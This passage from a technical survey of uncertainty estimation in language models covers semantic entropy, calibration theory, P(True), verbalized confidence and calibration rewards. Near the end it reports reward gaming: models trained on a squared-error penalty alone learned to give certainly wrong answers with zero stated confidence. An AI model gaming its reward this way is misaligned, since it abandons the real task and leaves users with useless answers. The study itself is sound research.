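where I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty score uses the eigenvalues λₖ of L:

U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

When every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate groups, U is the number of groups. Otherwise it is a kind of fractional count of meanings. For two answers with similarity w, U is 2/(1 + w), which gives 1 if they are equivalent, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.33 if their similarity is 0.5. A fractional count suits pairs such as "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to a question about which city Zeus was patron of, since they are neither equivalent nor unrelated. *Position* (2026) treats scores like this as a form of clustering.

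A second score from Lin and colleagues needs no eigenvalues. As given in *LUQ* (2024), it is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, this is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement have different meanings. For the Canberra example, it is 1 − (0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10²), or about 0.57. The average similarity of one answer to all the samples also gives a confidence score for that answer. In the 0-or-1 case, this is the share of samples that agree with it.

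Other methods use the same graph. Eccentricity, also from Lin and colleagues, uses the eigenvectors of L as coordinates for the answers and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which computes an entropy directly from the graph, without sorting the answers into separate groups. Since these scores can all use the same samples, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) recommends computing several and combining them into one confidence score.

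### Temperature and the number of samples

Semantic entropy depends on the sampling temperature, because temperature changes the distribution that the samples come from. In the Canberra example, sampling at temperature 0.5 raises Sydney's probability to 0.43 and lowers Melbourne's to 0.04, and the semantic entropy falls from 0.93 to 0.82 nats.

Kuhn and colleagues found that the AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5 on both question sets. Lower temperatures made the samples too similar to reveal uncertainty, while higher ones made them less accurate. At a temperature of 1.5 on CoQA, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the grouping step was right in only 61 of the 100 cases they labelled. Entropy without grouping did better than semantic entropy at high temperatures on that set. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and didn't find the method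 particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme, but they drew only from the most probable tokens, which excludes some nonsensical answers.

Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten in how well the entropy ranks questions. But ten samples can still give a poor estimate of the entropy itself, because rare meanings may not turn up. In the Canberra example, ten samples contain no Melbourne answer 35% of the time. If they contain six Canberra answers and four Sydney answers, the discrete entropy is 0.67 nats, well below the true 0.93.

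McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this error on five instruction-trained models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They treated an estimate from 100 samples and their token probabilities as the true value, and found that the discrete entropy of ten samples was too low on average.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see from the number they have seen only once. If n samples contain k meanings, f₁ of which appear once, the estimated total number of meanings is

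kn / (n − f₁)

Five Canberra answers, four Sydney answers and one Melbourne answer give an estimate of 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3, meanings. The formula divides by zero if every sample has a different meaning, so McCabe and colleagues use Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score in that case. Otherwise they take the larger of the two numbers, then adjust the entropy to account for the missing meanings.

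The correction reduced the mean squared error for every model and question set. On biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The corrected count of meanings also detected wrong answers well by itself, matching or beating many scores that are more elaborate.

Corrections help, but *SENECA* (2026) notes that no estimator of this kind of entropy is unbiased in general. A simpler correction, the Miller–Madow formula, adds (k − 1)/(2n) to the entropy, where k is the number of distinct meanings in a sample of n answers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) calculates that this adds at most 0.4 nats with five samples. For six Canberra answers and four Sydney answers, it adds 0.05, which raises the estimate only to 0.72, because the formula doesn't count meanings that are missing from the sample.

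### Getting the same information from one answer

Sampling five to ten answers to a question takes about five to ten times as much computation as generating one. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detection methods in *OpenHalDet* and found that gathering the evidence often took up most of a method's computation. Two methods use less computation because they try to estimate the spread of meanings from a single answer.

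In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. For each training question, they have the model write its most probable answer and store the hidden state at one layer and one token position. They then sample ten more answers, compute the discrete semantic entropy and label it high or low, choosing the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to predict this label from the hidden state. The correct answers to the training questions don't need to be known, since the labels come from the model's own samples. For a new question, the model writes only one answer, and running the probe takes little computation.

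The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They did nearly as well when Kossen and colleagues used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest values are less impressive because one question set contained many yes-or-no questions. These allow few distinct meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising that type of question.

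Another test suggests that the probes follow the model's uncertainty more closely than that. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well their semantic entropy probes and probes trained directly on whether answers were correct could detect wrong answers. The two did about equally well on the kinds of questions they had trained on. On new question sets, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than full sampling. Even a probe that reproduced semantic entropy perfectly would miss the errors that a model makes every time.

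*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) adds up probability over similar tokens rather than over whole answers. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar input vectors, so Cao and colleagues use these vectors to sort the vocabulary into clusters once, in advance. When the model writes a token, they add the probabilities of all the tokens in its cluster. They also include any token that matches the start of the remaining text, so if the answer continues with "television", the tokens "tele" and "televis" count. The confidence score is the product of these sums over the whole answer.

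In tests on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this score always had a higher AUROC than the plain sequence probability. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Question set | Sequence probability | With token clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| TriviaQA | 0.891 | 0.902 |
| WebQuestions | 0.747 | 0.766 |

The results were comparable to those of the best sampling methods and took far less computation. But the method can merge only alternative tokens at the same position. In the Canberra example, "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" start with unrelated tokens, so the score for "Canberra" would leave out the longer wording's 0.25 probability. The clusters also ignore context, so a word with two meanings can bring in probability from unrelated words. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation but note that models tend to give very low probability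 to words that don't fit the context, which may partly offset the problem.

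## When does the frequency of an answer match its accuracy?

We can estimate how often a model would give each answer by sampling, grouping and counting. Suppose a model answers Canberra in 70% of its samples. We could treat 70% as the probability that Canberra is correct if the model's most common answer is right about 70% of the time across all questions where that answer has a 70% share. Wagner and Abend argue that answer probabilities do not guarantee this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it does hold for base models that answer directly, and proposed an explanation that also predicts where it should fail.

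They start with a function B, which takes a question and an answer string and returns a class. They call it a collapsing function because it collapses many strings into one class. If the classes are meanings, "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" belong to the same one, and their probabilities add up as before. The largest class probability is the model's semantic confidence, and the class that has it is the leading answer. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if

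P(leading answer is correct, given semantic confidence c) = c, for every c

In the experiments, another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, collapses most of the responses by reducing each one to a core answer and then checking whether pairs of core answers agree. For most of the mathematical questions, a program instead extracts the final result and compares it with the others.

### Why training on text could produce calibration

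Suppose a base model is overconfident on some questions, where its leading answer has a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. On those questions, multiplying the probability of every string in the leading class by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3 would lower the leading class to 60%. The part of the training loss that depends on whether the answer falls in the leading class would drop from 0.696 to 0.673. The rest of the loss would stay the same, because strings inside the class would keep their relative probabilities, as would strings outside it.

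Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if it cannot reduce its loss by raising or lowering the probability of the leading class according to that probability's current value. The proof holds for any model, any set of questions and any collapsing function.

Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining has already made every adjustment the model could easily learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the model predicts text as well as possible, and they cite a theorem that supports a similar claim for an idealised form of training. One objection is that image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, even though training could have made the same kind of adjustment to them. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on new images has begun to rise, whereas developers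 of language models watch the loss on new text closely and stop before it rises.

The last step concerns which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a Canberra answer less likely it must change the probability of the first token, before the answer exists. The required change is

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × [1 + (e^τ − 1) g]

where τ sets the size and direction of the adjustment and g is the probability that the answer will end up in the leading class if it continues with this token. In the earlier four-answer example, reducing the Canberra class from 0.55 to 0.45 means lowering the first token "It" from 0.25 to about 0.20 and raising "Sydney" from 0.35 to about 0.43. The model can do this only if its computation already reflects that "It" leads to Canberra.

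Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has access to g at each token. This shows that the adjustment is simple to compute, but not that training would find it, so this step is only partly proved. The model only needs to be able to predict, from the question, which answers it is likely to give, even if it doesn't know which one is correct. Such a prediction is plausible for a question about Australia's capital, but much less so for a mathematical problem that takes ten steps to solve.

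In this theory, the "correct" answer is the one that follows the question in text like the training data. A model calibrated to such text is calibrated to the truth only if the text usually gives true answers. Trivia questions and their published answers probably meet this condition. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, to behave differently because its reference answers don't resemble what people usually write.

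### Testing the prediction

The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models trained with rewards or models that reason step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA.

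Every prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or with step-by-step reasoning. They tested the step-by-step style only on the mathematical problems. For each question they drew 50 samples at temperature 1, took the share of the most common answer as the confidence and checked whether that answer was correct. They measured the error with a smoothed version of the ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

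Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a sentence. No other combination was reliably calibrated. These are the calibration errors of four models on OpenMathInstruct:

| Version and answer style | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
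| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.086 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.527 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.209 |
| Post-trained, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

An error of 0.947 means that Qwen3-8B gave almost the same answer in every sample and was almost always wrong. This figure may overstate the problem, because Qwen models often reasoned at length even when asked for a short answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded the overlong responses and scored only the rest. The sentence row is probably a fairer comparison, and the post-trained Qwen3 models still had errors of about 0.5 there.

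Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A small model can be wrong about most trivia questions and still be calibrated, as long as its sampled answers differ often enough. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with model size, so this result may be specific to sampled answers.

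Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small amount of extra training to output the original model's eventual answer immediately after a GSM8K question. The models that learned to predict their own answers well were also well calibrated. The worst predictions and the largest calibration errors came from the models that reasoned step by step and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This fits the theory, but the comparison has only 15 points, all from one model family and one question set.

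### What post-training does to the probabilities

Well before this theory was proposed, researchers knew that post-training could harm calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D with how often that letter was correct, before and after post-training. The questions came from part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Each answer is a single token, so different wordings of the same answer don't need to be grouped. The base model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less closely. On a separate collection of exams, the two versions had similar average scores on multiple-choice questions. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the model's probabilities much more than its knowledge.

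The mismatch varies a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes a similar test on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Simple arithmetic shows why a reward for correct answers can cause overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right on 70 of them and answer B on the other 30. If the model gives A with probability p, the next-token loss is lowest at p = 0.7. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is

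0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, where the model gives A in every sample and is right 70% of the time. That is more accurate than giving A in 70% of samples, which would make it right only 58% of the time. But the share of samples that agree would no longer indicate how reliable the answer is.

Training on human preferences has a similar effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the trained model typically gives the preferred response more than 70% of their combined probability. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models tested in the paper had an ECE between 14% and 20%. Further training that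 included predicting the correct answers to questions in the relevant subject, with a penalty for miscalibration, reduced this to between 2% and 7%.

That repair suggests that the training objective matters more than whether a model has been turned into an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues found further evidence in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example responses with the same next-token loss were both better calibrated than the third version, which had also learned from pairs of better and worse responses. This evidence comes from only one family of models, however, and training on examples can have other drawbacks. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that each stage of post-training, including training on example responses, made a model's outputs less varied.

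Hu and colleagues also give examples in which answer frequencies are unrelated to knowledge. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, Llama-2-13B-chat assigned over 60% probability to "5". In other experiments, models could correctly state that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but their probability of sampling "heads" didn't match that figure.

The chat format may explain part of the poor calibration of post-trained models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested these models only in this format, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of post-training. Chat models often begin with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure", and their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are significantly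 more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

Rewards could also improve calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding a second reward to the usual one for correct answers. This second reward depends on how well agreement among a model's samples tracks correctness. It is meant to make the samples agree when the answer is right and keep them from all giving the same wrong one. Other methods train a model to state a calibrated confidence in its text.

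### What step-by-step reasoning does

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer's tokens becomes a poor guide to how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a model's reasoning on an arithmetic problem leads to 42 in 60% of samples and to 48 in 40%. In a sample where the reasoning leads to 48, the model might give "48" a probability of 0.99 once it has written "so the total is". That probability reflects only how well the answer follows from the reasoning, so a wrong answer can still get a probability near 1 if the reasoning contains a mistake.

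Li and colleagues write the probability that the model gives an answer, whatever its reasoning, as

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, reasoning) × P(reasoning | question)

The sum runs over every possible reasoning text. If 48 has a probability of 0.01 after reasoning that points to 42, the sum for 48 is 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.01, or about 0.40. Nobody can compute the full sum, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^800 texts of 200 tokens. Li and colleagues approximate it by finding up to ten tokens that most influenced the answer and trying likely alternatives to each, one at a time. Sampling can also estimate the sum, because each sample draws a new line of reasoning.

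Sampling avoids the inflated token probability, but the share of samples that give an answer may still not match its accuracy. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of samples, because reasoning errors led the other samples to many different wrong answers. An answer given in 60% of samples could therefore be right close to 100% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems, so no single correction would fix both.

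More recent reasoning models often succeed or fail consistently on a given question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew 50 responses to each of their training questions, with Qwen3-8B as their main model. Of these responses, 61% were to questions that the model answered correctly either every time or never. A model that is never right might give 50 different wrong answers or the same one 50 times, and the answer's share would be badly misleading only if the model repeated the same one. The 61% figure therefore doesn't establish how well answer shares match accuracy.

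Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, built a training method on the assumption that an answer's share of the samples approximates its chance of being correct. The method works without being given the correct answers. It rewards the model for giving the most common answer and for stating a confidence close to its answer's share. Zhang and colleagues prove that using shares instead of the true chances of being correct changes the confidence objective by at most twice the average gap between the two.

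Zhang and colleagues also warn that rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, which raises the confidence the model should state. Eventually, the model may give the same wrong answer in almost every sample, with a confidence near 1. To slow this feedback, they take the targets from a running average of the answers in earlier rounds of training. With this safeguard, the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, fell from 0.873 to 0.190. Since the training pushed stated confidence towards answer shares, some of the remaining error probably comes from shares that don't match accuracy.

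### From a set of questions to a single claim

Even perfect semantic calibration describes only an average. Suppose a model's most frequent answer makes up 70% of its samples on each of 100 questions, 50 about geography and 50 about old sports results. If that answer is right on 45 of the geography questions and 25 of the sports questions, it is right on 70 of the 100, so the model is calibrated at that level. But 70% is too low for the geography answers, which are right 90% of the time, and too high for the sports answers, which are right half the time.

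Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also applies to smaller groups of questions if the model can easily tell which group a question belongs to. For example, a model that can distinguish geography from sport should be calibrated on each. This probably explains how one base model can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. But the argument covers only distinctions that the model could easily have learned to use in training, and these won't include some of the differences between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong.

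This kind of calibration also covers only the leading answer. If a model answers Canberra in 70% of samples and Sydney in 20%, the theory doesn't imply that answers with a 20% share are right 20% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of all the classes at once too strong to expect in general. This matters when someone asks a chatbot a question only once, because the reply may not be the model's leading answer.

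A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a model gives an answer. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes the model's true probability of giving its leading answer from the share observed in a finite sample. If the model answers Canberra in seven of ten samples, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. More samples would narrow that interval, but they would only improve the estimate of how often the model answers Canberra.

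## Can a model judge its own answer when asked?

Another way to check an answer is to show it to the model again and ask whether it is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the standard form of this test, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

### P(True)

The model first generates an answer to the question at temperature 1. A second prompt contains the question, that answer labeled as a proposed answer, and a request to judge whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and ends just before the model's choice. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the option "True", which in this format is the probability of the letter A. If the proposed answer is "Sydney" and the model assigns 0.35 to A and 0.65 to B, P(True) is 0.35.

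The probability of the answer's own tokens no longer matters, so a long or unusual wording isn't penalised directly. The prompt also works for any statement, including each claim in a long text.

In a second version, the prompt lists five answers that the model sampled for the same question, and the model must then judge whether one of them is true. For example, the guesses at the third president of the United States are Thomas Jefferson (twice), James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington, and the model must judge "James Monroe".

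Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics and programming. Larger models judged their own answers better on almost every task. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be correct when their P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

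Calibration depended on the examples in the prompt. With six fixed examples, P(True) was typically close to 0.5, and almost all the largest model's arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, including wrong ones. With 20 examples from the task itself, P(True) was reasonably calibrated. The extra examples improved calibration much more than AUROC.

Showing the model its other samples clearly helped on tasks with short answers, but helped less on programs and written solutions. Some of the gain may come from repetition, since a list that includes Jefferson twice also gives the model some evidence of how often it produces each answer.

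Models were worse at judging their own answers than other text. The largest model was well calibrated on answer options written by people, except for some overconfidence at the extremes. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would rate valid and invalid.

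### P(IK): predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", from the question alone. P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. If 20 were correct, they included the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label at the question's last token.

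The table gives the largest model's AUROC for separating questions it answered correctly more than half the time from the rest. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
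| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

When P(IK) was trained on trivia, its ranking of questions partly carried over to other tasks, but its values often didn't. On a task of predicting missing words, it gave low scores to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get. P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

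P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409. On questions that only the second model got right, the averages were 0.408 for the first and 0.477 for the second. So P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

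Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested the same doubt more strictly by comparing versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining, using questions that one version got right and another got wrong. The difficulty of the question can't explain such a change. For Marin 8B, an open model, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the probability of its most likely answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions, nearly matching a confidence score trained on the same versions being tested (0.890). On the questions where the versions differed, the two AUROCs fell to 0.760 and 0.825. Even those figures make the methods look better than they are, because later versions are usually the correct ones. On TriviaQA, a rule that always favoured the later version reached 0.783. Training one confidence score on several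 versions at once improved the results.

### Asking for a number

Most chatbot users can't see token probabilities, but they can ask "How sure are you?" The reply is the model's verbalized confidence.

The percentage a model writes can disagree with P(True) because the two come from different predictions. Suppose a model puts 0.55 on "True" for the answer "Canberra". Asked for a percentage, it may still write "90%", because "90" only has to be the most likely next number. The probability of writing "90" might be 0.4, which doesn't have to match the 0.55 either. Post-training can also change how a model writes about confidence without changing its "True" and "False" probabilities by a matching amount.

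*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi et al., 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. When asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, the model answered York with a stated confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, only 6.6% of the model's answers were correct, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.661. On the easier TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.178.

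Stated confidence also seems to rank answers less well than token probabilities do. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the rescaled probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number and 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as a category. Stated confidence was a better guide to whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than to whether the answer was correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence contains information about abstention that the token probabilities lack. Both comparisons use the probability of the original answer, so they don't establish how stated confidence compares with P(True).

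An older study, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), did compare stated confidence with the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether a statement is true, a measure similar to P(True). It tested eight open models on 13,600 simple statements, half of them false. Both methods always worked better on the instruction-trained version of a model than on its base version. Their quality varied widely between models, and neither was consistently reliable.

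### What disturbs the verdict

The form of the question affects a model's verdict, which should depend only on the claim. Mahaut and colleagues warn that both of their prompting methods are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When they translated the statements into French and Polish, both methods also failed to stay above chance for some of the Mistral models.

The order of the options can matter more than their content. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), swapping which of the letters A and B meant "Yes" changed the verdict in 18 to 28 of 32 invented cases, depending on how the prompt presented the evidence. The test is tiny, but a model that behaves this way is mostly choosing a letter. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect question by question, because a preference for A on one question can cancel a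 preference for B on another in an average. In the open model OLMo-3, the effect varied more from question to question during the stage of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse responses.

A simple precaution is to ask twice, with the options reversed the second time, and average the two scores. If P(True) is 0.8 when "True" comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The gap of 0.4 is also a sign that the score is sensitive to the order of the options.

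A habit of saying yes is harder to isolate. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the model first chooses between options A and B, then answers a yes-or-no question about option A. If the model says "yes" more often than it chose A, it may have a tendency to agree. Another version asks whether the model disagrees with A, so that "no" expresses agreement with A. The reversal matters because a preference for the word "yes" need not be a tendency to agree with what a statement says, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out.

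Such a habit can ruin calibration without affecting the ranking. Suppose it triples the odds of "True" for every claim. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.82, and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.56. The first claim still ranks higher, but both scores are now above one half. Researchers have measured such a shift in the threshold for saying yes.

Better prompts can't remove errors that a model makes both when answering and when judging its answer. If its training text led it to answer "Sydney", the same text may lead it to put a high probability on "True" when it judges that answer, and nothing in the second prompt corrects the error. Judging can still help where checking is easier than answering, as with a proposed solution to an equation. But Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what people say.

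### Offering the model its own alternatives

P(True) asks about an answer in isolation, whereas a multiple-choice question lets the model compare. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options had letters, even on TruthfulQA, with its popular misconceptions. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, build such a question from the model's own answers:

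1. Take the model's greedy answer and sample eight more.
2. Group the answers by meaning with an entailment model.
3. List one answer from each group as an option, and add "None of the above".
4. Ask the model to choose, and use the probability of the greedy answer's letter as the confidence score.

In their example, the question is where the Eiffel Tower is. The samples "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris", "Rome", "It's Rome" and "Berlin" are reduced to three options, and "None of the above" is added as a fourth.

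The next table shows the AUROC for three of the seven models tested. Without the additional samples, only one answer is left to judge and the method reduces to P(True).

| Question set and method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, full method | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| TriviaQA, samples not grouped | 0.903 | 0.874 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA, no additional samples | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.789 |
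| Natural Questions, full method | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.821 |
| Natural Questions, samples not grouped | 0.778 | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| Natural Questions, no additional samples | 0.729 | 0.785 | 0.659 |

Grouping matters because probability would otherwise be split between "Paris" and "It's Paris" as separate options. For Qwen2.5-32B, listing ungrouped samples was worse than listing none. The full method had a lower (better) Brier score than P(True) for every model on both question sets. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, the scores were 0.084 and 0.117, respectively. The full method also beat semantic entropy and the other sampling methods tested, and with only two additional samples it was often competitive with methods that used 16.

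The method still needs access to token probabilities. If all the samples repeat the same mistake, the model's only alternative to that mistake is "None of the above", and Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were biased against that option. Newer models may use it better, but the results for clustered self-assessment don't isolate the effect of including the option.

### How much self-judgement a base model already has

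Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that base models already have most of the ability to judge their own answers and need only a little training to bring it out, although Mahaut and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base to answer open-ended requests and predict how GPT-5.4 would rate each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With a few examples in the prompt and no extra training, its predictions agreed with GPT-5.4's ratings at 0.50 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

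The training alternates between two stages. The first rewards the model for good answers and accurate rating predictions. The second replaces the predicted ratings with GPT-5.4's, leaves the answer unchanged, and trains the model only on the rating tokens. With 160 different examples, agreement rose from 0.702 to 0.746 on one set of requests and from about 0.51 to 0.609 on two others.

This is limited evidence about truth because correctness is only one of the five ratings, and the target is another model's opinion. Zhang and colleagues say the untrained model did much better than random guessing, but a model could do that by always predicting typical ratings.

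### Why the reward has to depend on the stated confidence

Training a model to state calibrated confidence requires a reward that depends on the confidence it states. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the stated confidence is 60% or 100%. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a well-founded correct answer.

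Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error that the Brier score averages. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (q − z)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so it is best to report p honestly. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Giving a worse answer for the sake of calibration therefore doesn't help.

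For the earlier answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, which averages 0.27. If the model states 0.6, it gets 0.84 or −0.36, which averages 0.36. The table also shows other choices and a reward that consists only of the squared-error penalty.

| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | With squared-error penalty | Penalty alone |
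|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model trained on the penalty alone does best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models learn to do this. Qwen2.5-3B, trained this way, had an accuracy close to zero on all four of their question sets.

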